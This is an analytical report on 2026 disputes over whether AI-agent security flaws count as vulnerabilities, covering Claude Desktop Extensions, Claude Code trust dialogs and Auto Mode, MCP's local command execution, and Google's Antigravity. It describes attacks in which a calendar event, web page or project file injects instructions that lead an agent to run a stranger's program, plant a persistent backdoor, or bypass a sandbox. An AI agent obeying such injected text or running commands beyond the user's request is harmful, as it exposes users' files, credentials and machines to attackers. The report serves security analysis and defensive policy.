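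Closing those routes means removing features. Users would hardly miss images from unknown websites, but an assistant that could never email anyone outside the company would be much less useful. A vendor can reasonably argue that a feature is worth some risk, but it should make that argument instead of saying that nobody can fix prompt injection. The inbox assistant's vendor could keep outside email but require the user's approval before a contract leaves the company. The protection would then depend on whether the user understood what they were approving.

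## Does a user's permission make the result intended?

In two 2026 disputes, researchers showed that a stranger could run code on a user's computer through one of Anthropic's agents. Anthropic declined both times to call this a vulnerability, because the user had given permission. In one case, the user had installed extensions and let them run without prompts, and in the other, had accepted a dialog about trusting a folder.

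### The calendar event that ran a program

Claude Desktop is Anthropic's application for using Claude on a personal computer. Users can add extensions, which are packaged MCP servers that connect Claude to other programs and services. These extensions run with the user's full privileges, unlike browser extensions, which run in a sandbox. They can therefore read the user's files, use stored passwords and run commands.

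On February 9, 2026, the security company LayerX published *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*. In its test, Claude had access to Google Calendar and to Desktop Commander, an extension that can run commands. The user asked Claude to check the latest calendar events and "take care of it". One event contained plain instructions to download a program and run it, and Claude followed them. LayerX said the flaw affected 50 extensions and more than 10,000 active users.

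Anthropic replied that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. The disagreement was about what the user had agreed to. CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) reported that nobody disputed the basic facts.

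LayerX's argument runs as follows:

1. A stranger who can put an event on a user's calendar can write text that Claude will read.
2. A user who asks Claude to take care of calendar events has not asked it to run a stranger's program.
3. Claude runs the program anyway, without checking with the user.
4. A product that lets a stranger run code the user has not authorized has a vulnerability.
5. Therefore, Claude Desktop has a vulnerability, and Anthropic should fix it.

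Anthropic's argument, put together from its statements to the two publications, is this:

1. The user chose to install these tools and gave them permission to run without prompts.
2. The tools can reach only what the user's own permissions allow.
3. The user's configuration and the computer's existing security controls therefore define the security boundary.
4. The attack uses only powers that the user granted.
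5. Therefore, the attack crosses no boundary and falls outside the threat model.

LayerX's second premise and Anthropic's fourth can both be true, because the user gave Claude the power to run commands but never asked for this command. Anthropic's conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that someone who grants a power accepts every use of it, including uses a stranger requests. Microsoft relied on a similar premise when it first rejected DogWalk because the attack did nothing the user couldn't already do.

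LayerX also stressed that no confirmation appeared when the program ran, while Anthropic stressed that the user had earlier agreed to skip confirmations. This resembles variant (c) of the inbox example, in which the user turned confirmations off last month. LayerX asked only for explicit, informed consent "at minimum once" before calendar data reaches a program that can run commands. Anthropic could answer that the user did consent once, but the user had approved each tool separately, which is different from agreeing that text from one tool could control another.

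### Checking the score of 10 out of 10

LayerX gave the flaw a CVSS score of 10.0, the maximum. Roy Paz, the company's principal security researcher, told Infosecurity Magazine that the score was based on versions 3.0 and 4.0 of the standard. LayerX did not publish the inputs, but those for version 3 are easy to reconstruct, because a flaw scores 10.0 only if all five inputs that describe the attack have their most severe value.

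| Input | Value needed for 10.0 | Does the calendar attack fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | Yes. Claude fetches the event over the internet. |
| Attack complexity | Low | Perhaps. LayerX called the attack reliable but gave no success rate. |
| Privileges required | None | Yes, if a stranger can add the event by sending an invitation. |
| User interaction | None | No. The user has to type a request. |
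| Scope | Changed | Doubtful. The program runs with the user's own privileges. |
| Impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability | High | Yes. The attacker can do whatever the user can. |

User interaction is the weakest of these. CVSS counts any necessary action by a person other than the attacker, and this attack doesn't start until the user types a request. eSecurity Planet's *10K Claude Desktop Users Exposed by Zero-Click Vulnerability* reports that LayerX chose 10.0 because the attack needed no clicks or explicit approval and the victim didn't notice it until too late. But typing a request is an action, and CVSS doesn't measure whether the victim notices. LayerX's best defense is that people normally use an assistant by typing such requests, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to do anything unusual. Microsoft apparently reasoned similarly when it rated the Copilot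 flaw CVE-2026-24299 critical even though the victim had typed a greeting.

The scope input is also questionable. Scope changes when a flaw in one component lets an attacker affect something that a different security authority protects, as when code escapes from a sandbox. Claude's extensions have no sandbox to escape from, which weakens LayerX's case for the maximum score, even though the missing sandbox is the design choice LayerX criticized most.

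With user interaction set to "required", the version 3 score falls to 9.6, which is still critical. Changing the scope to "unchanged" as well lowers it to 8.8, and also changing the attack complexity to "high" lowers it to 7.5. In version 4.0 too, only attacks that need no user interaction can score 10.0. LayerX overstated the score, but the flaw is serious even at 7.5.

Even a correct score would not have rebutted Anthropic's position, because CVSS scoring starts from the assumption that a vulnerability exists. Under current CVSS guidance, scorers also assume that the product is in the vulnerable configuration. The score therefore does not reflect that the user had installed a tool for running commands and allowed it to run without prompts, which Anthropic considered decisive.

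### Before and after the trust dialog

Anthropic's rulings on Claude Code show more precisely which flaws it considers vulnerabilities and which it considers intended behavior. A software project can include settings files for Claude Code, so that everyone on a team gets the same tools. Anyone who can change the project can change those files, including a stranger who publishes a malicious project. When a developer first opens a project, Claude Code displays a dialog asking whether to trust the folder.

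*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws that the security company Check Point found in Claude Code. The best known involved settings that approved a project's MCP servers automatically. An MCP server is a program, so starting one means running code. Claude Code started the servers before the developer could read the trust dialog. Check Point reported this on September 3, 2025, and Anthropic fixed it within three weeks and published CVE-2025-59536 in October. Another flaw let a project make Claude Code send the developer's Anthropic access key to an attacker before the developer had answered the dialog. Anthropic fixed that too and published CVE-2026-21852.

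In spring 2026, the security company Adversa AI reported in its *TrustFall* that after a developer chose "Yes, I trust this folder", a project could still approve its own MCP servers and start them at once with the developer's full privileges. According to *TrustFall*, Anthropic ruled this outside its threat model. Anthropic said that the dialog is the boundary, that accepting it means consenting to the project's whole configuration, and that the earlier CVE had concerned code that ran before consent.

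The harm was much the same in the two MCP cases, since a stranger's program ran with the developer's privileges. Consent was what separated the accepted report from the rejected one. However, Check Point's remaining finding fits this rule badly:

| Finding | Had the user agreed? | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Check Point: project commands run at startup | Yes, but the dialog did not mention them | Added a clearer warning and published an advisory |
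| Check Point: MCP servers start early | No | Fixed it and published a CVE |
| Check Point: access key leaks | No | Fixed it and published a CVE |
| Adversa: MCP servers start after the click | Yes, but the dialog did not mention them | Ruled it outside the threat model |

In the first row, Donenfeld and Vanunu clicked "Yes, proceed", and commands from the project's settings then ran without further warning. They expected another prompt because the dialog said Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". In August 2025 Anthropic evidently thought a click on an unclear dialog was not enough, because its fix was a clearer dialog.

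The new dialog warned that a project's MCP settings could run code. Adversa AI reports that it also let the developer trust the folder with MCP turned off. Starting with version 2.1 of Claude Code, a shorter "Quick safety check" replaced it, which didn't mention MCP or offer that option. Anthropic had apparently removed a warning it had introduced as a security fix, and then treated acceptance of the shorter dialog as full consent.

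Anthropic has a reasonable reply. The dialog that misled Check Point implied that Claude Code would ask again, but the current one states that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". A developer who accepts this has at least agreed that code may run. However, the wording covers only files "here", and an MCP server can also read files elsewhere on the computer, including passwords and the developer's other projects.

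Anthropic already prevents a project from giving some kinds of consent on the developer's behalf. According to its *permission modes* documentation, a project's settings cannot turn on the mode that skips permission checks. When Adversa tested Claude Code, a project that tried this triggered a red warning with "No, exit" as the default answer. Starting the project's own MCP servers triggered no such warning, though Adversa considers it more dangerous because the servers run code without any decision by Claude. Anthropic answered that the two settings affect different parts of the product and that the extra warning was an additional layer of defense. This explains why the warning exists, but not what a developer authorizes by accepting the ordinary dialog.

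Adversa complained that developers could not give informed consent, but it did not dispute Anthropic's right to draw the boundary. It found that Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI also start a project's servers after one confirmation, with "trust" or "yes" as the default. Gemini CLI lists the servers by name, Cursor CLI gives a general warning about MCP, and Copilot CLI doesn't mention MCP. Adversa concluded that this was an industry convention, which a researcher can't privately report to one vendor. But the comparison shows that a vendor can keep the same boundary and still tell people more about what they are accepting.

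### Pipelines where nobody sees the dialog

Software teams often use automated pipelines to build and test every proposed change, and Claude Code can run in a pipeline to review those changes. According to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, there is no terminal for a dialog to appear in. An outsider who proposes a change containing a malicious MCP configuration can therefore run code without anyone clicking. Adversa AI demonstrated this in its own test project, where the pipeline sent out a planted secret key within seconds.

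A pipeline without a dialog is the hardest case for Anthropic's position, because if the dialog is the boundary, such a pipeline has no boundary. Anthropic could say that the person who set up the pipeline consented by deciding to run Claude Code on outsiders' proposals, but that person agreed before the malicious proposal existed and could not have inspected it. The official tool for running Claude Code in GitHub pipelines also turned on a project's MCP servers automatically, so whoever set it up may not have known the servers would be on.

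Anthropic is more cautious about the actions Claude tries to take while it works. According to its permission documentation, recent versions of Claude Code deny any action that needs approval in an automated run, unless someone has approved it in advance or chosen a different mode. If Anthropic applied the same rule to a project's MCP servers, they would stay off until the pipeline's owner had named the ones to allow.

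### What the permission covered

Consent is a good defense when people know what they are agreeing to and can refuse it. Anthropic can more plausibly say that users have a choice about Desktop Extensions than about the trust dialog. Nobody has to install an extension that runs commands, and a user who wants one can keep its prompts on. A developer who needs to work on a project with Claude Code, though, has to accept the whole folder. Developers can turn off project-supplied servers beforehand through a setting that the project can't override, but only those who already know about the danger will look for it.

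It is less clear whether users of Desktop Extensions knew what they were agreeing to. Anthropic advised them to take the same care as when installing other third-party software. With ordinary software, the main danger is a dishonest or careless maker, so a careful user checks who made it. That check would not have helped here, because the calendar connection and Desktop Commander can both come from honest makers and work exactly as described. The danger comes from combining them, and the attacker is someone the user never dealt with.

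A user could also have a good reason to turn off prompts, such as not wanting to confirm the same harmless commands fifty times a day. As in variant (c), that is not the same as letting strangers direct the assistant, but the user could only turn prompts on or off and had no way to express the difference.

Anthropic's best answer is that a legitimate request can require the same actions as an attack. If a colleague's calendar event asks for a report by noon, a helpful assistant may have to open files and run programs. Claude cannot reliably tell that event from a hostile one, and Anthropic told CSO Online that all language models are susceptible to prompt injection. On this view, people who connect a command-running tool to an assistant that reads outside text have accepted a known risk. That argument is persuasive when the user is a security engineer, but much less so for ordinary office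 workers who might install an extension with one click.

### How carefully people click

Much of the best evidence that users approve prompts out of habit comes from Anthropic itself. In May 2026, less than three weeks after Adversa published its report, Anthropic called asking users to approve each action "fallible" in *How we contain Claude across products*. Users had approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and the more prompts they saw, the less attention they paid to each.

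A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most of the requests are probably safe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) therefore describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding tasks. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behavior mattered. In each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

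The testers were working in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than with their own files. Anthropic also had a reason to want people to do poorly, since it was promoting an automatic alternative. But the result is awkward for Anthropic too, because the company relies on users' permission when it rejects reports. If seven in eight testers approve an obviously dangerous command, a user's click is weak evidence that they accepted a danger the dialog doesn't mention.

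The experiment tested repeated prompts about single commands, whereas a trust dialog normally appears once per project, so people may read it more closely. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users must have rejected some of those plans for their quality rather than their safety, but the rejections show that people don't approve everything. But Adversa AI says that developers click through trust prompts dozens of times a week, and SecurityWeek pointed out that developers are likely to accept because the agent seems to be doing its normal job.

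Anthropic's alternative is Auto Mode, in which a second model checks Claude's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. On August 14, 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. According to Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic that month closed Johann Rehberger's report of a successful attack on Auto Mode as "informative", reportedly because it considers the mode a convenience and not a security boundary. Rehberger's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) also warns that the mode is no substitute for running an agent in isolation, and Anthropic's own documentation says it "does not guarantee safety".

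That ruling is consistent with what Anthropic had told users, and with how Microsoft treats its "defense in depth" protections for Windows. But it is harder to justify by users' consent than the Desktop Extensions ruling was. People who had never chosen a mode got Auto Mode by default, with a notice inside the product, and ignoring a notice is a weaker form of permission than installing a tool or clicking "yes".

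### The case for powerful tools

The most practical objection is that an agent with no powers is useless. A coding agent that can't run commands can't test its own code, and an assistant that must not act on calendar events can't manage a calendar. Roy Ben Alta, a former director of AI at Meta, told CSO Online that "you can't fix autonomous agents being able to chain actions together" because that is their purpose. Ben Alta thought companies should control which extensions their staff install, as they do with other privileged software. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, and a tool that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation.

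This is a strong reason for letting agents run commands, but a weaker one for letting them do so at a stranger's request without asking the user. Ben Alta also wanted Anthropic to improve its permission boundaries. Rock Lambros, who runs the security firm RockCyber, noted that Anthropic had already built sandboxing for Claude Code but released Desktop Extensions without it. Paz said that Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet all ask before going beyond the user's explicit instructions. The comparison is imperfect because, according to LayerX, most rival agents work inside a browser and have less access to the computer. Still, these products suggest that an agent can use several tools and sometimes stop to ask. Paz expected a proper fix for Claude Desktop to take weeks and require a full redesign.

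More prompts would not necessarily help, because of how people respond to them. A useful prompt would have to be rare and specific. Claude could run routine commands freely and ask for permission only when a command came from something it had just read, such as a calendar event. If the prompt also named the event, its sender and the program about to run, like the one in variant (b), Anthropic's argument would be much stronger.

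An automatic check could do part of this work without tiring anyone. But when Anthropic introduced Auto Mode in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it still recommended isolated environments. As long as Anthropic doesn't treat the check as a boundary, it can close reports that the check failed as informative, and users who want a limit that doesn't depend on a model's judgment have to set up isolation themselves.

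## Who must fix a danger in a protocol that others build on?

Anthropic made both products in the last two disputes, so it could have changed them itself. A third dispute, in 2026, was over MCP itself. Anthropic created MCP in 2024 and donated it in December 2025 to a foundation within the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. By then, many other developers had built products on it. The security company OX Security found that strangers could run commands on computers that host some of these products, and it wanted Anthropic to fix the cause in MCP. Anthropic replied that MCP was working as intended and that the other developers had to protect their own products.

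### How MCP starts a local tool

MCP servers are programs that give an AI application its tools. Some run elsewhere on the internet. Others run on the same computer as the application and exchange messages with it over STDIO (standard input and output), the basic channels programs use to pass text to each other. The application has to start a local server itself, so the application's configuration contains a command to run.

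Developers usually add MCP to a product with one of the official software development kits (SDKs), which run whatever command they receive. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains that a kit detects whether the command started an MCP server only after running it, so a command that starts something else still runs before the application gets an error. Checking first wouldn't be easy, because the only sure way to learn whether a program is an MCP server is to start it. Any earlier check would have to assess the command itself.

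This isn't a problem when users write their own configuration, since they can already run any program on their own computers. It is dangerous when an application lets someone else supply the command. Suppose a company hosts an agent-building tool on a web server, with a page for adding MCP servers. A visitor who enters a command on that page runs it on the company's machine, which may hold passwords and customer data.

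### What OX Security found

OX's research began with a flaw of this kind in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*. OX contacted Anthropic on January 7, 2026, and published its findings in mid-April, after more than 30 private disclosures to the makers of affected software. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists twelve CVEs from this work, all in products built on MCP rather than in MCP itself. It also lists five that other researchers had obtained for similar flaws.

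The simplest case was LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI workflows. Anyone who could reach its settings page could add a local MCP server without logging in. OX reported this on January 11, and the maintainers first responded directly on March 18. Letta AI, a platform for building agents, offered only remote servers in its interface, but its machines still accepted local ones if someone altered the request. OX used this to run commands on Letta's live service. It ran commands on six live services in all.

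In the coding tool Windsurf, an attacker without access to a settings page could use hidden instructions on a website to make the agent add a server to its own configuration. Windsurf then started the server without asking the user. OX found related problems in Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, but those tools required at least one approval, and their makers did not consider the behavior a vulnerability.

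OX also submitted a harmless test entry to 11 directories where developers look for MCP servers, and nine published it without a security review, according to TechTalks' *Anthropic’s MCP vulnerability*. GitHub's directory rejected it.

### How many systems were exposed

The headline of OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* combines observations with estimates. Using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, OX found 7,374 servers, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, and 915 publicly reachable copies of LangFlow. The figure of 200,000 is about 27 times the number of servers OX observed. *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that OX extrapolated it from servers on public addresses with STDIO active. Active STDIO does not show that a stranger can choose the command, so even some of the observed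 servers may not have been open to attack.

The 150 million downloads are roughly the total for three packages: 73 million for MCP's Python kit, 57 million for LiteLLM, which connects applications to different models, and 22 million for FastMCP, a tool for building MCP servers. The last two depend on the first, so a single installation may count twice. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* adds that automated build systems and mirrors inflate such counts. It reported no confirmed attacks at the time of writing.

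The CVEs and the six live services are better evidence than either large number because they show that developers of separate products made the same dangerous mistake.

### Why Anthropic and others declined

Anthropic told OX that running the command was an explicit part of how local servers work, and said, "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". It considered developers responsible for checking input, and it did not object when OX said it would publish. About a week after OX's first report, Anthropic changed its security guidance to say that STDIO adapters "should be used with caution". OX considered this change ineffective, according to MCPProxy (2026).

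Other organizations gave similar answers. Flyingpenguin, the blog of a developer with a competing tool, quotes them from OX's report. LangChain, which makes a widely used kit for AI applications, said the application's author was responsible for checking untrusted input. FastMCP's maintainers said the MCP specification called for starting a program. Cursor pointed out that the user had to accept the change to the configuration.

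Google replied differently about Gemini CLI, calling the problem a known issue with no fix planned soon. It chose to wait but did not claim that the behavior is intended. OX still lists Gemini CLI among the products whose makers dismissed its findings as expected behavior.

Some makers answered that their products run MCP servers in a sandbox. OX agrees that this can protect other users' data, but an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or to disguise the source of other attacks.

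According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the part of the Linux Foundation that now hosts MCP, the protocol was designed for a single application talking to a program on the same computer. Anthropic's phrase "secure default" is reasonable for that situation, because STDIO opens no network port for an outsider to attack. But many of the products with CVEs are web applications, where the person entering the command may not own the computer. The kits behave the same way in both settings, so a default that is secure on a laptop can be dangerous in a web application.

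### What OX wanted changed

OX proposed four changes, and Anthropic declined all of them, according to flyingpenguin. Each would have had a cost for people already using MCP:

| Proposal | Cost to existing users | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Start only servers named in a fixed list | Products that let people type in a command would need a redesign | Someone has to vet each server on the list |
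| Block high-risk commands by default | Servers that need a blocked command would stop working | Permitted programs can often run other programs |
| Require a "dangerous mode" setting before running commands that can vary | Developers would have to update working code | A kit cannot tell whether a stranger supplied the command |
| Have directories require signed descriptions from verified authors | Authors would have to prove their identity and document each server | It does nothing for web applications like LangFlow |

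Flowise, another tool for building AI workflows, shows what blocking commands would involve. It had already limited MCP configurations to a few approved programs, but OX got around this by giving one of those programs an option that ran another command. Flowise then blocked that option and several others. According to Obsidian Security's *1-Click RCE in Flowise (CVE-2026-40933)*, these blocks interfered with legitimate servers, and Obsidian's researchers still found a way around them. They did not report the new bypass because they expected each fix to lead to another.

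A software developer commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* explained that an attacker who can choose which server to start can put malicious code inside the server and start it with an ordinary command. Blocking commands in the official kits would therefore have inconvenienced many users without protecting them for long. Anthropic was right to be skeptical of OX's claim that one change would instantly protect every product built on MCP.

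Rejecting the "dangerous mode" setting is harder to justify. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads OX's research team, told TechTalks that the kits could block arbitrary commands by default and let developers allow them with a clearly named setting. Developers would then see the warning at least once, in the line of code that creates the danger, whereas guidance in a separate document reaches only those who look for it. Automated scanners could also search for the setting. It would not stop a careless developer, and if every local server needed it, developers would soon add it out of habit.

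### Is it worse than installing a package?

Ben Hirschberg, a co-founder of the security company ARMO, thinks OX singled out MCP because of Anthropic's fame. In *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* (2026), he accepts that the downstream CVEs are real but points out that ordinary developer tools also turn configuration files into commands. Jupyter, which data scientists use to run code, has started programs named in such files since about 2015. The package manager npm can run a command from a package during installation, and the Shai-Hulud worm used this in 2025 to spread through more than 795 packages.

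Git, which tracks changes to software projects, runs scripts from a folder called "hooks", and nobody considers that a vulnerability. But in 2024, researchers found that a malicious project could write its own script into that folder while a developer was copying the project. That flaw got a CVE because an outsider's input had reached a place meant only for the user's own scripts. By the same reasoning, the flaw is in LangFlow's open settings page, not in MCP.

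Hirschberg also ranks tools by how well they protect users from an unwanted command. The highest-ranked is direnv, which loads settings from a file when a developer enters a folder and asks for approval again whenever that file changes. MCP ranks in the middle because Claude Desktop and Cursor ask users to approve each server. Some older tools don't ask for any approval.

That comparison works for programs on a developer's own computer, but less well for a web application, where the attacker fills in the form and doesn't need the owner's approval. It also overstates the protection in some local tools, since a project can approve its own servers in Claude Code once the developer trusts the folder.

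Patch Day Alert calls Hirschberg's argument "technically substantive and practically irrelevant", because the same mistake appeared in one product after another. This is a good reason to make the kits' defaults safer, even if the developers are responsible for the mistake and the defaults are not a vulnerability. SQL injection also came from mistakes by individual developers, and safer defaults made those mistakes harder to make.

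Hirschberg agrees with OX that AI agents create one new danger. Older tools rely on a person to review a configuration file before anything runs it, but an agent can edit the file after reading a hostile web page. Hirschberg thinks the whole industry should strengthen approval for every tool of this kind.

Obsidian Security considers local mode a vulnerability when a less trusted person or file can influence what a more trusted system starts, with no permission check, isolation or explicit approval in between. This test distinguishes vulnerabilities from intended behavior in most of the cases. Under it, LangFlow's open settings page is a vulnerability, but a developer installing a server on a laptop is not.

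Flowise also fails the test. Users share workflows as files, and Obsidian found that importing one could start a command hidden inside before the user saved or ran anything. LiteLLM still runs commands, but its fix passes the test because only administrators can now add the servers that need them.

The test is harder to apply to single-user tools such as GPT Researcher, which people sometimes put on a public server without adding a login. Obsidian calls these cases "more debatable". The maintainers treated the behavior as normal for a local tool even after researchers obtained CVEs for it.

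### Dividing the work

Cloud computing companies and their customers once had a similar argument about who was to blame for a breach. They settled on a shared responsibility model, in which the provider secures the hardware and underlying systems, while customers secure their data, accounts and settings. The division depends on the service. A customer who rents a bare virtual machine has much more to secure than one who uses a finished application.

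Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* proposes something similar for AI. For products that accept plugins and tools, vendors would enforce sandboxing and permissions, and customers would vet what they install. The proposal has no separate role for the maintainers of a protocol. A version for agents that includes them might look like this:

| Party | What it controls | What it would be responsible for |
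|---|---|---|
| Model maker | How the model responds to hostile text | Making attacks less likely to succeed and publishing how often they still do |
| Protocol maintainer | The official kits and the specification | Choosing safe defaults, labeling functions that run commands and coordinating fixes |
| Application developer | Who can change the configuration | Requiring logins, keeping strangers from choosing commands and isolating servers |
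| User or employer | What to install and where to run it | Vetting servers, limiting their access and keeping local tools off the public internet |

Under this division, LangFlow's developers would bear most of the responsibility for its flaw because they left the settings page open. The people who put a tool designed for local use on the internet would bear some. Windsurf's developers would be responsible for letting the agent start a new server without approval, although a more resistant model would also have helped. In both cases, the protocol's maintainers could have made the danger more obvious to developers.

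Only the application developer knows whether a command came from a stranger, so Anthropic was right that the kits could not solve the whole problem. But the maintainers can warn every developer with a single change, which no application developer can do. Many of those developers have little security training, and they may let an AI assistant write the code that connects to MCP.

Shared responsibility can also leave gaps. HashiCorp makes an MCP server for Vault, its product for storing passwords and other secrets. Its *Security model for Vault MCP server* excludes weaknesses in the underlying AI model from the threat model, which is understandable because HashiCorp does not control the AI model. But if the AI model's maker also excludes what happens when someone connects a tool, nobody is responsible for an attack that hijacks the model to misuse the tool. The parties would have to agree on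 who handles such attacks, and developers who download a free kit have no contract with its maintainers that could settle this.

Responsibility is easier to divide when one company fills several roles. With Desktop Extensions, Anthropic made the model, the application and the protocol, so the only others it could hold responsible were the extensions' makers and the user.

### What has changed since, and who would rule today

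MCP's main rule on starting local servers is older than OX's report. In *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, Delimarsky (2025) proposed that applications with one-click installation show the exact command and get the user's approval before running it. The rule took effect with the November 2025 update, according to Auth0. The rule helps against a malicious link or directory entry, but not in a case like LangFlow's, where the attacker is the person who would see the warning.

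On July 28, 2026, the maintainers released the largest revision of MCP so far. Its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) covers sessions, authorization and many other subjects, but lists no change to how local mode runs commands. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) describes repeated improvements to how applications prove their identity, which mainly concern remote servers. *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (SC Media, 2026) reports that the cloud company Akamai found that the new version removes some risks but leaves more of the work to developers and operators, whereas OX had asked for less of it to be left to them.

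The maintainers' *Security Best Practices* for the Model Context Protocol calls STDIO "not inherently vulnerable" and recommends, but does not require, that applications run local servers in a sandbox. The project's security policy warns that STDIO "is not a sandbox" and that starting a malicious server is enough to let it run code. The policy does treat injection bugs in the official kits as vulnerabilities, so a researcher could argue that failing to check a command counts as one. The maintainers could answer that the kit is supposed to run the command it receives.

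The procedure for deciding has changed more than the rule. In early 2026, researchers used a HackerOne program to report flaws in the kits that Anthropic maintained. They now report flaws privately through GitHub to the maintainers of the affected kit, who assess the report and check whether other kits have the same problem. If the cause is in the specification, the kit's maintainers discuss it with the specification's maintainers. GitHub assigns any CVE.

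Anthropic still has a lot of influence. Tom's Hardware reported in April that Anthropic remained responsible for the official kits even though the Linux Foundation governed the protocol. A Security Interest Group, set up in June, examines threats and passes them to whichever group can act on them. Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter* lists two facilitators, both from Anthropic, and other members from GitHub, Nordstrom, Saxo Bank and Broadcom. The charter covers the isolation of local servers. It lists the integrity of the software that applications download and run as an open question, with nobody assigned to it.

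Membership is open to anyone, so OX could bring its proposals there. A "dangerous mode" setting might need only a change to the kits. Removing local mode would take much longer, because a rule adopted in July requires the maintainers to give at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature from the specification.

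## What happens after the vendor has ruled?

Anthropic has so far kept its ruling on MCP's local mode, but vendors have reversed other rulings within days. In some cases, a vendor paid for a report and changed its product but never told customers they had been at risk. In another case, OpenAI's bounty program gave the same researchers three different answers in two days.

### Three reports on Google's Antigravity

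Google released Antigravity, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, on November 18, 2025, and researchers began finding security problems the same day. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes five that Johann Rehberger demonstrated, including ways to steal a developer's passwords and run commands on their computer. Google had based the editor on code licensed from Windsurf, and Rehberger had reported many of the same flaws to Windsurf in May. Rehberger guessed that the launch had surprised Google's security team.

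On November 19, Adam Swanda reported that a web page could hijack the agent by imitating the special messages that the editor sends to its own model. Google had instructed the model to obey those messages without mentioning them to the user. The next day, Google replied that this was "Intended Behavior" and linked to a page of known issues. Swanda published five days later because, according to the account reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025), Google already knew about the problem and considered it out of scope. Swanda thought the known issue, which concerned leaks through images, was "a little different" but understood why Google might treat all such injections as one risk.

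Google was working to fix the known issues, as Willison (2025) points out in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, so the "intended behavior" label was misleading. Another researcher, p1njc70r, got the same answer about a leak through images. Google may have used that status for any report it did not want to track as new. "Already known" would have been more accurate and would have told users that the behavior was a problem.

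The security company Mindgard reported a more serious flaw on November 19. Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) explains that a malicious project could make the agent change one of Antigravity's settings files, outside the project's folder. From then on, the editor would run the attacker's program every time it started, whichever project the developer opened. Reinstalling the editor did not help. The attack required the developer to trust the malicious project first, but the agent never finished loading for anyone who refused. The trust dialog warned that the agent might leak or lose data, but did not mention a lasting backdoor.

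Google closed this report on November 21 as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", saying "we already know about this issue". Mindgard objected, and Google reopened the report the same day. One of Google's known issues covered code execution, but only when the agent was set to run terminal commands at its own discretion. Google had asked researchers to report attacks that worked with that setting off. Mindgard's attack worked with it off and also bypassed a setting meant to keep the agent away from files outside the project.

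Mindgard also argued that the flaw was not a prompt injection, because Antigravity is designed to obey the rules file that comes with a project. This argument is weaker, because an attacker may have written the project, in which case the rules file contains the attacker's instructions just as a hostile email does. Google had reason to recognize the method as a known one, but it overlooked that the result was new.

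On November 25, the day Mindgard published its findings, Google broadened the data-leak entry on its known-issues page to cover "multiple vectors" without telling Mindgard. The new wording still did not describe a lasting backdoor. Google has to update the page as it learns more, but it was also using the page to reject reports. If it changes the page without recording the change, researchers may be unable to show that their reports were new when they sent them.

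After Mindgard published, Google said it had filed a bug with the product team, which would decide whether a fix was needed. Google thought the flaw was probably not severe enough for a reward, though a panel would look again. Google had therefore withdrawn its first ruling without promising to change anything.

A third company, Pillar Security, had a much better result. It reported a flaw on January 6, 2026, and Google fixed it on February 28 and paid a bounty, according to CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google’s Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* (2026). The flaw let an attacker bypass Secure Mode, Antigravity's highest security setting, which runs the agent's commands in a sandbox, restricts network access and blocks writes outside the project. The attack worked because a built-in file search tool ran before Secure Mode could check it. Pillar's Dan Lisichkin wrote that an attacker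 could run code "under the exact configuration a security-conscious user would rely on to prevent it".

### Does one principle explain the Antigravity rulings?

The simplest explanation is that Google accepts a report if the attack defeats a protection the user has turned on:

| Report | Protection that the attack defeated | What Google did |
|---|---|---|
| Swanda | None in the demonstration, where the user still had to accept the agent's change to a file | Closed it as intended behavior |
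| Mindgard | The block on automatic commands and the limit on files outside the project | Closed it as intended behavior, then reopened it and sent it to the product team |
| Pillar | Secure Mode | Fixed the flaw and paid a bounty |

This principle fits Swanda's and Pillar's reports and resembles GitHub's rule about required confirmations. It also explains why Google reopened Mindgard's report, but not why Google initially closed it. The closure looks like a triage mistake, since Google used its own page to invite reports of attacks that worked with automatic commands off.

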